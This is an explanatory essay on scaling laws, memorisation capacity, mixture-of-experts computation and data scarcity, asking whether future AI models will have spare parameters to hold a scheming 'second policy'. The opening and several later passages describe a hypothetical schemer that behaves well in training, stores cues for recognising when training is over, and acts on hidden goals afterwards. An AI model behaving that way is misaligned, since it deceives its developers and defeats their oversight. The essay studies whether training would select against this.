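# Whether future frontier AI models will be more or less limited by their number of parameters

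## Three measures of parameter scarcity

A scheming AI model would behave well in training so that it could keep goals its trainers did not intend, and act on them later. One reason to doubt that training produces such schemers is the capacity-cost argument. A schemer needs a second policy (a way of behaving that a network stores beside the one training rewards), and this takes up parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, that the main task could use. Training should therefore select against it. The argument is only as strong as the main task's need for those parameters. A network might need more parameters in three senses: extra parameters might reduce its error more than extra data would, it might lack the room to store what its training text contains, or it might have plenty of room but do too little computation on each word. A model can have a severe shortage in one sense and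 none in another, so a trend that relieves one shortage may not affect the others.

### The parameter share of reducible loss

Developers judge the main phase of training by loss, the average error in predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the curve that most later work starts from. It goes by the name of the Chinchilla law, after a 70-billion-parameter model that they then trained to its recipe:

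L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the lowest loss any model could reach, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that even an ideal predictor would face. The term A/N^α is the loss added by having too small a model, and α sets how fast it shrinks towards zero as N grows. The term B/D^β is the loss added by having too little data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) divides the loss in much the same way, into an irreducible part, a part due to the model's size and a part due to limited data.

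Scaling cannot reduce E, so the reducible loss is the sum of the other two terms, A/N^α and B/D^β. The share of that loss that comes from having too few parameters is A/N^α divided by the sum. A model with a high share is capacity-bound, meaning a bigger network would help it more than a bigger dataset.

The constants matter a good deal here, and the original ones were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication from the research organisation Epoch AI, showed that the 2022 constants fail to fit the 2022 data. The optimiser had stopped too early, and rounding in the published figures made the misfit worse. The replication worked from 240 training runs, whose sizes and losses the researchers recovered from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Their refit is

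L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Its parameter term is 0.081 and its data term is 0.075, so its parameter share is 52%. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, like one of the Llama 3 models of 2024, has a parameter term of 0.173 and a data term of 0.032, which raises the parameter share to 85%.

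Compute-optimal training explains why Chinchilla's parameter share is near one half. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget who makes the model 1% larger must cut the tokens by about 1%. The larger model lowers the parameter term by about α per cent, and the lost tokens raise the data term by about β per cent. At the best split the two changes cancel, so α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β, which gives a parameter share of β/(α + β). With the refitted exponents this is 51% at every budget. On this measure, a compute-optimal model with ten trillion parameters would be exactly as limited by its parameters as one with ten million. The share changes when a developer departs from the optimal split, above all by overtraining, which means using more tokens than would give the lowest loss for the compute spent.

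The parameter term's share of the remaining error can rise without parameters becoming any scarcer. The same 8-billion-parameter model has a share of 51% when trained on 160 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Training it on 15 trillion tokens raises the share to 85% by shrinking the data term, but the parameter term stays at 0.173 because it does not depend on D. Under this law, removing 1% of the parameters therefore does the same damage to an overtrained model as to a balanced one of equal size. This is a problem for the capacity-cost argument, which depends on parameters being valuable in themselves, not merely accounting for most of the remaining error.

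Whether the awkwardness is real depends on whether the parameter and data terms simply add, as the Chinchilla law assumes. *Skaling* (2026) compares that law with one that couples parameters and data, and the coupled law mostly predicts held-out runs better. In one comparison, the error on the farthest extrapolations falls from 9.82 to 1.57; in another, it falls only from 2.46 to 2.32. In a coupled law, the value of a parameter can depend on how much data the model sees, so overtraining could make parameters more valuable. The evidence favours some coupling but does not yet establish how much more valuable parameters would become for a model at frontier scale.

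There are also more ordinary reasons for caution. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs used 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. Chinchilla exceeds both ranges, and 15 trillion tokens is thirty times the largest number used in those runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the law on the same runs and found that it describes them well when fitted to all of them, but that its predictions for held-out larger runs get worse as the gap in compute grows. The law's constants also depend on which ratios of tokens to parameters the training runs cover. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), two fits on the same Wikipedia text with different coverage gave values for A of 239 and 4.26 million.

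Using the unrounded 2022 constants instead of the refit lowers the share from 52% to 37% for the first worked model and from 85% to 71% for the second. The gap between the models hardly changes, so the comparison is much more reliable than either percentage.

### Storage: bits held against bits offered

A different line of work tries to count, in bits, what a network contains. Loss, which is an average over all text, doesn't measure this directly.

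In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformer language models on sequences of tokens drawn uniformly at random. Such data contains no general patterns to learn, so any improvement in the models' predictions must come from memorising particular sequences. The researchers measured memorisation by how many bits the trained model saved in encoding the dataset. As the dataset grew, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, across models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Increasing the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models used little of the extra precision for memorisation.

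They then repeated the experiment on real web text. While the dataset was small enough to fit, the models memorised it. Once the data exceeded capacity, the models memorised individual passages less and began to predict unseen text better. Morris and colleagues theorise, without claiming to have shown it, that a network that can no longer store each passage separately has to reuse information across passages, and that this reuse is generalisation. If they are right, a shortage of capacity changes what a network learns, which is the sort of effect the capacity-cost argument relies on.

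Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage of facts instead of random tokens. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city, and wrote these details out as English biographies. Each person's six attributes contain about 47.6 bits of information. A formula converts the trained model's errors on names and attributes into the minimum number of bits its weights must hold. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters peaked at 2 bits per parameter or a little more, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures to each fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit. (One epoch, or full pass over the dataset, can include many exposures to the same fact. A single pass through Wikipedia may well present the capital of the United States a thousand times.) The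 models could also use the stored facts to answer questions about people whose biographies they had seen only as running text.

The figure of 2 bits per parameter held for deep and shallow models, for three different architectures, and even when the researchers removed all the feed-forward layers, where many people had assumed that facts reside. Rounding the weights to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li used only one off-the-shelf rounding method, however, and suspect that rounding during training would preserve more capacity.

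They also tried a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer holds many blocks, or experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. With 32 experts per layer, the model used 8.8% of its parameters for any one token. Its capacity per stored parameter fell by a factor of only 1.3, or 1.5 at 100 exposures. A sparse network can therefore store knowledge in most of its weights even though it uses few of them for each token.

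Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as many tokens of junk, which described a vast population of other people, each of whom appeared too seldom for the model to learn anything about them. At 100 exposures to each useful fact, the junk reduced the model's capacity for those facts twentyfold. At 300, 600 and 1,000 exposures, capacity was lower by factors of only 3, 1.5 and 1.3, compared with the 100-exposure run without junk. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage cut the twentyfold reduction to twofold, and highly repetitive junk did no harm. The junk mainly slowed learning, since longer training on the same mixture should not have recovered so much capacity if junk had permanently occupied the weights. A model can therefore hold far less than its size allows simply because it has not been trained for long enough, and such a model has spare parameters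 whatever its loss.

The first study's figure is 3.6 bits per parameter and the second's is 2 because a network trained on random tokens only has to memorise them, while one trained on biographies must also learn sentence patterns and link each attribute to the right name. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reaches a figure close to 2, though its results at first seem to contradict both studies. Its experiments tuned training far more carefully than earlier work, showed each fact up to 40,000 times, and searched for the smallest one-layer network that could recall a given set of facts perfectly. The width required grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, containing about 700,000 bits, the layer itself had 4,617 parameters.

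The embedding table, the list of numbers that represents each token as it enters the network, complicates this result. In these experiments every entity had its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts and came to hold 99% of all parameters. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter at their six largest dataset sizes, with signs of levelling off. Their networks are tiny, and a frontier model does not have one token per entity, so the logarithmic law may not carry over. Still, three different methods now give figures between 2 and 4 bits per parameter, and a factor of two will turn out to be small compared with the differences between real models.

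Dividing a model's storage by its number of training tokens shows those differences. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues point to a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which can store about 0.002 bits per training token. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens can store 0.09, and one with a trillion parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens can store 0.23. The largest of these models can therefore store more than a hundred times as many bits per token as the smallest, although they were trained on nearly the same amount of text.

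The Chinchilla floor gives one estimate of how many bits a token offers. A loss of 1.82 in natural-log units is 2.6 bits, roughly what it would take to record a given token of text even with a perfect model of the language. Storing 15 trillion tokens word for word would then take about 11 trillion parameters. By that standard, the text exceeds the capacity of every model just mentioned, by a factor of eleven for the largest and more than a thousand for the smallest.

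A model doesn't need to store text verbatim, and counting facts gives a very different picture. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together run to 20.5 billion words and contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a well-trained model of 7 billion parameters could hold. A web crawl also contains many more obscure facts, such as the serial numbers of random products. Whether an 8-billion-parameter model is short of storage therefore depends on how many of these obscure facts it is expected to hold. A large training corpus will nearly always contain some rarer fact that did not fit, so networks are normally full, and fullness is little evidence that parameters are scarce. Scarcity depends on how much the most useful fact left out would have improved the model's performance on the training objective.

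Some indirect evidence suggests that smaller models use more of their weights' capacity. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 27 compressed models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters on the definitions of 429 rare English words. At the harshest setting, about 2.6 bits per weight, every model below 2 billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of the definitions it had given correctly before compression, while those above about 3 billion mostly kept theirs. Among the Qwen2.5 models, which share a vocabulary, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 67% and the 7-billion-parameter model lost under 4%. Compression damaged knowledge of rare words more than of common ones. These results are consistent with small networks storing their least-used knowledge without redundancy and larger ones storing it with some. Compression is an imprecise test, however, and compressed builds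 of the same model from two different providers gave different results, so the percentages partly depend on how the models were compressed.

### Computation per token

A network could have enough parameters to store everything it needs and still do badly because it cannot do enough computation on each token. In an ordinary dense transformer, every parameter helps process every token, so storage and computation rise together and N stands for both. In a mixture-of-experts model, the two can vary independently. The total number of parameters determines how much the network can store, while the number of active parameters, those used for any one token, determines how much arithmetic it does per token. The number of layers determines how many sequential steps it can perform before it must produce an output.

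*Mixture of Parrots* (2024) separates the effects of total and active parameters by comparing dense and mixture-of-experts models on two tasks: looking up phone book entries, which requires only memory, and finding the shortest path through graphs the model had never seen. Adding experts improved phone book lookup but did not consistently help on 50-node graphs, where performance tracked active parameters instead. The number of layers was fixed and each token passed through two experts, so the active count varied only with the network's width. The paper's theory also ties performance on graph problems to width.

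Graph puzzles differ greatly from ordinary language, but *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in language models. The team trained families of models under fixed compute budgets while varying total parameters, active parameters and the number of experts per token. Scores on memory tests improved with total parameters. Among models with identical training loss, those that used more computation per token scored higher on reasoning tests. Neither later reinforcement learning nor extra computation during answering changed the pattern.

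The parameter share is calculated from loss alone, so it cannot distinguish between two models with identical training loss, even though one is short of capacity in a way the other is not. A developer could lower loss by adding experts and conclude that the model had become less capacity-bound, even though the model's reasoning had not improved.

Depth matters separately from width. Basareh and colleagues cite Chen and Zou (2024), who found that a single attention layer was enough to memorise sequences, while reasoning and generalisation needed at least two or three. In Basareh and colleagues' own experiments, with width fixed, adding layers up to a total of sixteen raised the number of facts a network could memorise, but less than proportionally. The size of this gain is tentative, because the deeper networks used most of their allotted training time and might have memorised more with longer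 training. Together, these results suggest that reasoning requires extra layers, but that adding layers is a rather inefficient way to increase storage.

A serious weakness of computation per token as a measure is that nobody has a formula for it like the Chinchilla law. Researchers can count active parameters and layers, and see that more of either helps on certain tasks, but they have no accepted way to convert those counts into a percentage of the remaining error. For now, they can use the measure to compare models.

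### Two hard cases

An overtrained small model and a huge sparse model trained on little text make a good test, because we intuitively expect the small one to have too few parameters and the huge one to have more than enough. The table applies the Epoch refit and the 3.6-bit figure to both, and to some models between them. The sparse models have a trillion parameters in total and use one in thirty of them for each token. Each sparse model has two parameter shares, one calculated from its total parameters and one from its active parameters, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to dense models, which leaves it unclear which count to use for N.

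| Model | Training tokens | Parameter share of reducible loss | Storable bits per token | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 8 billion | 15 trillion | 85% | 0.002 | 8 billion |
| Dense, 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 52% | 0.18 | 70 billion |
| Dense, 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 59% | 0.09 | 405 billion |
| Sparse, 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 51% (total) or 77% (active) | 0.23 | 33 billion |
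| Sparse, 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 28% (total) or 55% (active) | 3.6 | 33 billion |

Parameters are scarce in the small model by all three measures. Its parameter share is the highest in the table, it has about a hundredth of Chinchilla's storage for each token, and it does the least computation. It is therefore the model most likely to be capacity-bound. Under the additive law, however, its parameters are worth no more than those of any other 8-billion-parameter model. Its long training would raise their value only if there were a coupling between parameters and data.

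The huge sparse model trained on a trillion tokens has room for about 3.6 bits per token, or 2.8 after the 1.3-fold discount that Allen-Zhu and Li found for 32 experts. Verbatim storage would take 2.6 bits per token, so in principle the model could hold all its training text. Yet it uses 33 billion parameters for each token, fewer than half of Chinchilla's 70 billion. The parameter share is 28% or 55% depending on which parameter count goes into the formula, so it doesn't settle whether the model is short of parameters. Both figures also assume that every token is new. A developer this short of text would probably repeat it, and Lovelace and colleagues find that the penalty for repetition grows with the number of parameters per unique token.

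The same model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens is less extreme but no easier to classify. Its storage per token is close to Chinchilla's, and identical to two decimal places after the discount, but its computation per token is still less than half of Chinchilla's. It has more than twice the storage of the dense 405-billion-parameter model and about a twelfth of the computation, so which of the two has scarcer parameters depends on the measure used.

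The capacity-cost argument therefore depends largely on whether a second policy mainly needs storage or computation. If the policy is mostly stored material, such as cues for recognising when training is over and a record of how to behave afterwards, a huge sparse model trained on little text has plenty of room for it. If the policy needs a lot of inference while processing each token, it uses active parameters and layers, and the same model has less of that capacity to spare than a dense model a tenth of its size.

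## Running out of text and repeating it

Whether a model has too many parameters or too few depends partly on how much text there is to train it on, and the computation used for training is growing much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 3% a year for web text and a fourfold increase each year in the computation used for pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. At those rates, three years add 9% to the text and multiply the computation by 64. In Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, gave a higher figure of about 7% a year for data on the internet, but that is still far slower than the growth in computation.

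### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024) estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text good enough for training, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Researchers still rely on this estimate. The paper's 80% interval for the date when training will use all of this text is 2026 to 2032. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives only the early end of that range, 2026, as the date. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the central estimate.

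The date when text runs out depends heavily on overtraining. If developers keep to the compute-optimal split, the text is enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 operations, which Villalobos and colleagues expected in 2028. Overtraining by a factor of 5 would exhaust the text by 2027, and overtraining by a factor of 100 would have exhausted it by 2025. A developer who wants small models that are cheap to run will therefore hit the limit sooner than one who builds large models.

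In their estimate of 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues count text more than once if a developer can usefully repeat it, which raised the estimate by a factor of 2 to 5. Without repetition, the stock is roughly 60 to 150 trillion tokens, so a developer who reaches the 300 trillion limit will have been repeating text for some time already. In 2022 they forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They later moved the date to about 2028, partly because they allowed for repetition and partly because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web text can train models better than curated collections of books and papers do.

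The best text runs out even sooner. Lovelace and colleagues note that developers filter web text aggressively and repeat the parts they like most, and that collections of mathematics, code or text in less common languages are often far smaller than a large training budget could use. People also write a shrinking share of new web text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) puts the share of crawlable pages with AI-generated text at about one in four in August 2026, so even 3% a year may overstate the growth in human writing. However, the estimate leaves out private text, and willdepue's newsletter essay *A Stargate for Data* describes AI companies moving to exclusive, hand-collected corpora.

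### More epochs, more parameters or both

Training a dense model with N parameters for R epochs on U unique tokens takes about 6·N·U·R operations. A developer who cannot increase U can use more compute on a single model only by raising N, R or both.

Villalobos and colleagues use "undertraining" to mean adding parameters while the dataset stays the same size. They estimate that it can deliver the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before progress levels off. Under the refitted Chinchilla law from the previous section, progress must level off because adding parameters can't reduce the data term, which is 0.011 with 300 trillion tokens. A dense model with 15 trillion parameters (20 tokens for each) has a parameter term of 0.013, which gives a parameter share of 54%. Making the model ten times larger cuts the share to 35%, and a hundred times larger cuts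 it to 19%, so on this account models become less limited by their parameters as they grow on a fixed supply of text.

An influential early study pointed the other way. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, kept the Chinchilla law but replaced the token count with a quantity of effective data:

D̂ = U · [1 + R\* · (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R\*))]

R\* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. The first repeat is worth almost as much as fresh text, and each later one is worth less. Lovelace and colleagues fitted this formula to their own training runs and got an R\* of 7.75. At that value, 4 epochs of the same text are worth as much as 3.5 epochs of fresh text, 16 epochs are worth as much as 7.6, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 8.75.

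Muennighoff and colleagues discounted parameters in the same way, so that parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for U unique tokens counted for less and less. With both discounts, the best use of spare compute was to train a smaller model for more epochs. If that were right, a shortage of text would do little to make parameters plentiful, because developers would respond by training on the same text more times instead of making the model larger.

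The formula wrongly implies that repetition can become useless but never harmful, because D̂ never falls as R rises. Real networks overfit, which means they keep improving on text they have seen while getting worse on text they have not. Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 study acknowledged this discrepancy and removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting its law.

### What repetition costs

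Lovelace and colleagues gave repeated tokens full credit as data and charged for overfitting separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·R)^β + P·(R − 1)^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

With a single epoch, the last term is zero, which leaves the Chinchilla law. In the simplest version, all three exponents in the penalty equal 1, which reduces it to P·(R − 1)·N/U. To fit the constants, the team trained models of nine sizes, from 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of filtered web text for up to 16 epochs. The larger models were trained on only some of the corpora. The full law explained 99% of the variation in loss among the runs with repetition, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. It also fitted the published runs of the 2023 study better than that study's own formula did.

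The fitted value of δ is 1.68, so each additional epoch adds a larger penalty than the one before. For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, one epoch leaves a data term of 1.41. Eight epochs cut the data term to 0.58 and add a penalty of 0.13, for a much lower total of 0.71. Sixteen epochs cut the data term to 0.43 but raise the penalty to 0.48, for a total of 0.91, so the model ends up worse than it was at eight.

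Because the penalty rises steeply with epochs, beyond a certain level of compute a developer does better to enlarge the model and repeat the text fewer times. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the configuration with the lowest predicted loss under each law. The table gives their results for 500 million unique tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Operations | How the configuration was chosen | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
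|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^19 | Chinchilla law, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 2 × 10^19 | Effective-data law of 2023 | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| 2 × 10^19 | Overfitting-penalty law | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |
| 3 × 10^19 | Overfitting-penalty law | 5 billion | 2 | 18.16 |
| 3 × 10^19 | Overfitting-penalty law, ten times the weight decay | 2.5 billion | 4 | 16.63 |

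For the same compute, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for 3 epochs clearly beat one with 700 million parameters trained for 10. The larger model has 4.4 parameters for every unique token, 88 times the ratio in Chinchilla. It is also nearly twice as large as any model in the grid used to fit the law, so the result supports the law beyond the range of model sizes it was fitted to.

The disagreement with the 2023 study arose because Muennighoff and colleagues took the underlying Chinchilla constants from points that Hoffmann and colleagues had published, instead of fitting them to their own runs. Those constants did not carry over, because the two groups prepared their text differently and used different training code. The borrowed constants explain only 71% of the variation among the 2023 study's single-epoch runs, which involve no repetition, while constants fitted to the same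 runs explain 99%. The discount on excess parameters had mostly been compensating for this error. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants, the number that governs the discount rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, which effectively removes the discount, and the 2023 formula then also favoured larger models and fewer epochs.

In the table, the 5-billion-parameter run used 50% more compute than the 2.2-billion-parameter run and did worse. Baron and colleagues showed that this follows from the law. For a corpus of 100 million tokens, the law gives the lowest loss at a budget of around 10^18 operations, and beyond that more compute raises the loss for a while. Extra compute should not hurt, because a developer can always leave it unused, so something is wrong with the training recipe. The last row shows the cause, which is that Lovelace and colleagues held weight decay constant as their models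 grew, although the larger models needed more of it.

### Weight decay, ensembles and distillation

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, so a weight keeps its size only if updates from the data offset the shrinkage. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text to see how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of epochs for each. The team then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for every model size. The best weight decay was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest models.

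With that tuning, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, up to 1.4 billion parameters, or 7 for each unique token. That is 140 times Chinchilla's ratio. The losses lie close to the curve

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions. The exponent is about three times the one in the Chinchilla law, and Kim and colleagues take it as a sign that larger models help more when training makes better use of the data. It also means that the help runs out quickly. At 1.4 billion parameters, the second term is down to about 0.04, and that is all a developer could gain by making the network infinitely large.

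Kim and colleagues reached a lower loss with ensembles, averaging the predictions of several networks that differed only in their random seed. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter networks had a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single network of any size. The estimated limit for infinitely many infinitely large networks is 3.17, compared with a best loss of 3.75 for single networks at the usual weight decay. These limits deserve some suspicion because they come from curves fitted to other fitted curves. The best ensemble the team trained, with five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, reached a loss that the usual recipe would need an estimated 3.75 times as much text to match.

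Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every token. The team therefore distilled an ensemble of eight networks into one by training a new network on a mixture of the original text and text sampled from the ensemble. The ensemble had 2.4 billion parameters in total and a loss of 3.32, while the new network had 300 million and a loss of 3.36. Ordinary training with tuned weight decay had only reduced the loss of a network that size to 3.57, so distillation kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of its parameters. Distilling a single 300-million-parameter network into a new one of the same size also helped, giving a loss of about 3.43.

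We think this is the study's most informative result about scarcity. A better training signal produced a much better model with the same number of parameters, 300 million, so the original network's error cannot have come mainly from a lack of parameters.

Work from 2026 supports the main findings and qualifies some of them. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that strong weight decay helps. When they trained a model with 257 million parameters repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the loss was 3.88 at the usual setting and 3.42 with strong decay and retuned training. Also hiding random words in the input reduced the loss a little further at every size they tried, a benefit they estimate as equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

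Diffusion language models use a similar kind of masking, learning to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate by extrapolation that such a model with 10 billion parameters could be trained on the same trillion tokens about 1,100 times before it started to get worse. By their formula, doubling the model's size reduces that number by about a third. However, Xu and colleagues found that diffusion and ordinary models reach comparable losses when both are trained with strong weight decay, so much of the apparent advantage of diffusion models came from comparing them with poorly tuned ordinary models.

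Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a law in which every corpus has a best model size, beyond which a larger network does worse even with unlimited compute. Kim and colleagues saw no such turning point, but they retuned the training recipe for every model size, while Bryant and Liu fit their law to one recipe at a time. The best size may therefore simply result from leaving weight decay fixed. Still, retuning may not be enough to keep the loss falling as compute grows. Baron and colleagues fitted rules for adjusting weight decay and learning rate, then applied them at up to 12 times the compute used for fitting. With single networks, the loss eventually rose again, though at a higher budget than before. It kept falling only when they could also spend compute on ensembles.

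In their allocation for 100 million tokens, the best model size and number of epochs both grow quickly at first and then level off, and further compute goes into more ensemble members rather than larger models. At 10^19 operations this recipe reached a loss of 3.27, against 3.35 for the older one, and at 10^20 it got below 3.20. Lovelace and colleagues are right that a developer short of text should build a larger model than Muennighoff and colleagues would have advised in 2023, but the advice to build larger models does not hold up as a plan for spending unlimited compute.

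### From 500 million tokens to 15 trillion

All of these experiments are tiny compared with frontier training runs. Most of the models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and Kim and colleagues' main corpus of 200 million tokens is 75,000 times smaller than Llama 3's. Kim and colleagues found similar savings in text on corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens, which is encouraging, but that range spans only a factor of eight. Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot confirm their exponents at frontier scale.

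Applying their law to a dense model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion unique tokens shows how much this matters. A second epoch would lower the data term by 0.0030. In the simplest version of the law, it would add a penalty of 0.0015, so it would be worthwhile. In the full version, the penalty is 0.025, about eight times the gain, so even one repeat would make the model considerably worse. Both versions fit the small runs well, but their penalties differ by a factor of 16 at this scale because the penalty in the full version grows when the model and the corpus grow in proportion.

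The size of the corpus also determines when ensembles become worthwhile. Baron and colleagues estimate that two networks beat one once training compute exceeds about 1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of unique tokens. For 100 trillion unique tokens, this comes to about 6 × 10^30 operations, roughly a hundred times the training compute that Villalobos and colleagues expected in 2028. The rule comes from corpora of at most 400 million tokens, so the estimate is unreliable. Still, it suggests that general web text will not soon reach the conditions of these experiments, in which compute is practically unlimited and text is extremely scarce. Specialised text may reach them much earlier because its corpora are small. Kim and colleagues tested ensembling with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight scored slightly higher on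 mathematics tests than a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens.

### Effects on the three measures of scarcity

A shortage of text lowers the parameter share. When the reducible loss includes the overfitting penalty, the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted give a share of 40% for the 700-million-parameter model in the table and 32% for the 2.2-billion-parameter model.

The benefit of adding parameters falls much further. If the 2.2-billion-parameter model had 1% more parameters and still trained for 3 epochs, its parameter term would fall by 0.0010 but its overfitting penalty would rise by 0.0019, making the model worse overall. Its size is still the best choice for the budget, because a smaller model would need more epochs to use up the compute, and those would do even more harm. Kim and colleagues' curve shows that strong weight decay removes the harm from extra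 parameters but leaves only a small benefit.

Xu and colleagues provide more general evidence on how a shortage of text affects models of different sizes. The Chinchilla law has separate terms for parameters and data, with no interaction between them, so it predicts that cutting the text from 400 million tokens to 100 million should raise the loss by the same amount for a model of any size. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the cut raised the loss more for larger models. A shortage of text therefore reduces the benefit of adding parameters, as well as shrinking the share of the error that comes from having too few of them.

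Training on repeated text gives the network a use for its spare parameters, because it can memorise the text. The losses above are for text that the model has not seen, but training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on text that it has. Memorising a repeated passage reduces that loss, even when it does nothing for new text. A second policy would therefore have to compete with memorised text for parameters that the developer would regard as surplus.

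Repetition increases the competition for storage when a network is too small to memorise its whole corpus, but a network well above that size has room for nearly anything. At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing a corpus word for word takes about 0.7 parameters per unique token. The trillion-parameter model with 15 trillion tokens has only a tenth of that, and more epochs would give memorised text more chances to fill its storage. The 2.2-billion-parameter model in the table has six times what it needs, so it could memorise everything and have most of its storage left. A developer who started from Chinchilla's ratio and put a fourfold yearly growth in compute entirely into dense parameters would pass 0.7 parameters per token in about two years, though it is unclear whether anyone will build such models.

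Heavy weight decay penalizes every weight, whether or not the main task needs it. A second policy that training seldom exercises would face this penalty without much support from the data, which may or may not be enough to remove it. The same shortage of text that frees up parameters also gives developers a reason to use stronger decay. In Baron and colleagues' fit, the best weight decay rises by about a third when the model doubles in size and by more than half when the number of epochs doubles, and it falls by almost half when the amount of unique text doubles. But developers won't necessarily use heavy decay. Kim and colleagues' ensembles worked best with half the decay and twice the epochs for each member, and in the experiment on mathematics, stronger decay did not help.

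Distillation can make the deployed model small again. Kim and colleagues' ensemble of eight had 12 parameters per unique token, and its student had 1.5. The student learned from the ensemble's samples as well as the original text, so it had more to learn per parameter. Whether parameters are scarce in a model therefore depends partly on whether it is the network that first learned from the text or a smaller copy. Distillation from sampled text also passes on only what the samples reveal, so the student would have no obvious way to learn a second policy that never appeared in them.

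Computation per token depends on which of these options the developer picks. Training for more epochs leaves it unchanged. A larger dense model does more arithmetic on each token, and if it is deeper it also takes more steps in sequence. An ensemble of eight does eight times the arithmetic of one member but takes no more steps in sequence, because the members run in parallel and combine only their final predictions. Distilling the ensemble into a student the size of one member reduces computation per token to that of one member, however much compute went into training.

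## Whether synthetic data uses up capacity

Developers who run short of human text can have a model write more. If a network learned as much from this synthetic text as from new human text, developers could add tokens as fast as parameters, and the shortage of text would never leave a network with spare parameters. If it learned very little, training on synthetic text would be much like repeating the original corpus, with the added expense of generating the text. How much a network learns from synthetic text depends on what that text contains that the original corpus did not.

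### Kinds of synthetic text

In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing document, for example as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. In distillation, a stronger model writes text from its own knowledge, often given only a topic or an outline. Developers can also generate problems with solutions that a program or a second model checks, and save transcripts of agents at work, which record the model's commands and their results. These kinds overlap, because a strong model that rephrases a page may add information that wasn't on the page.

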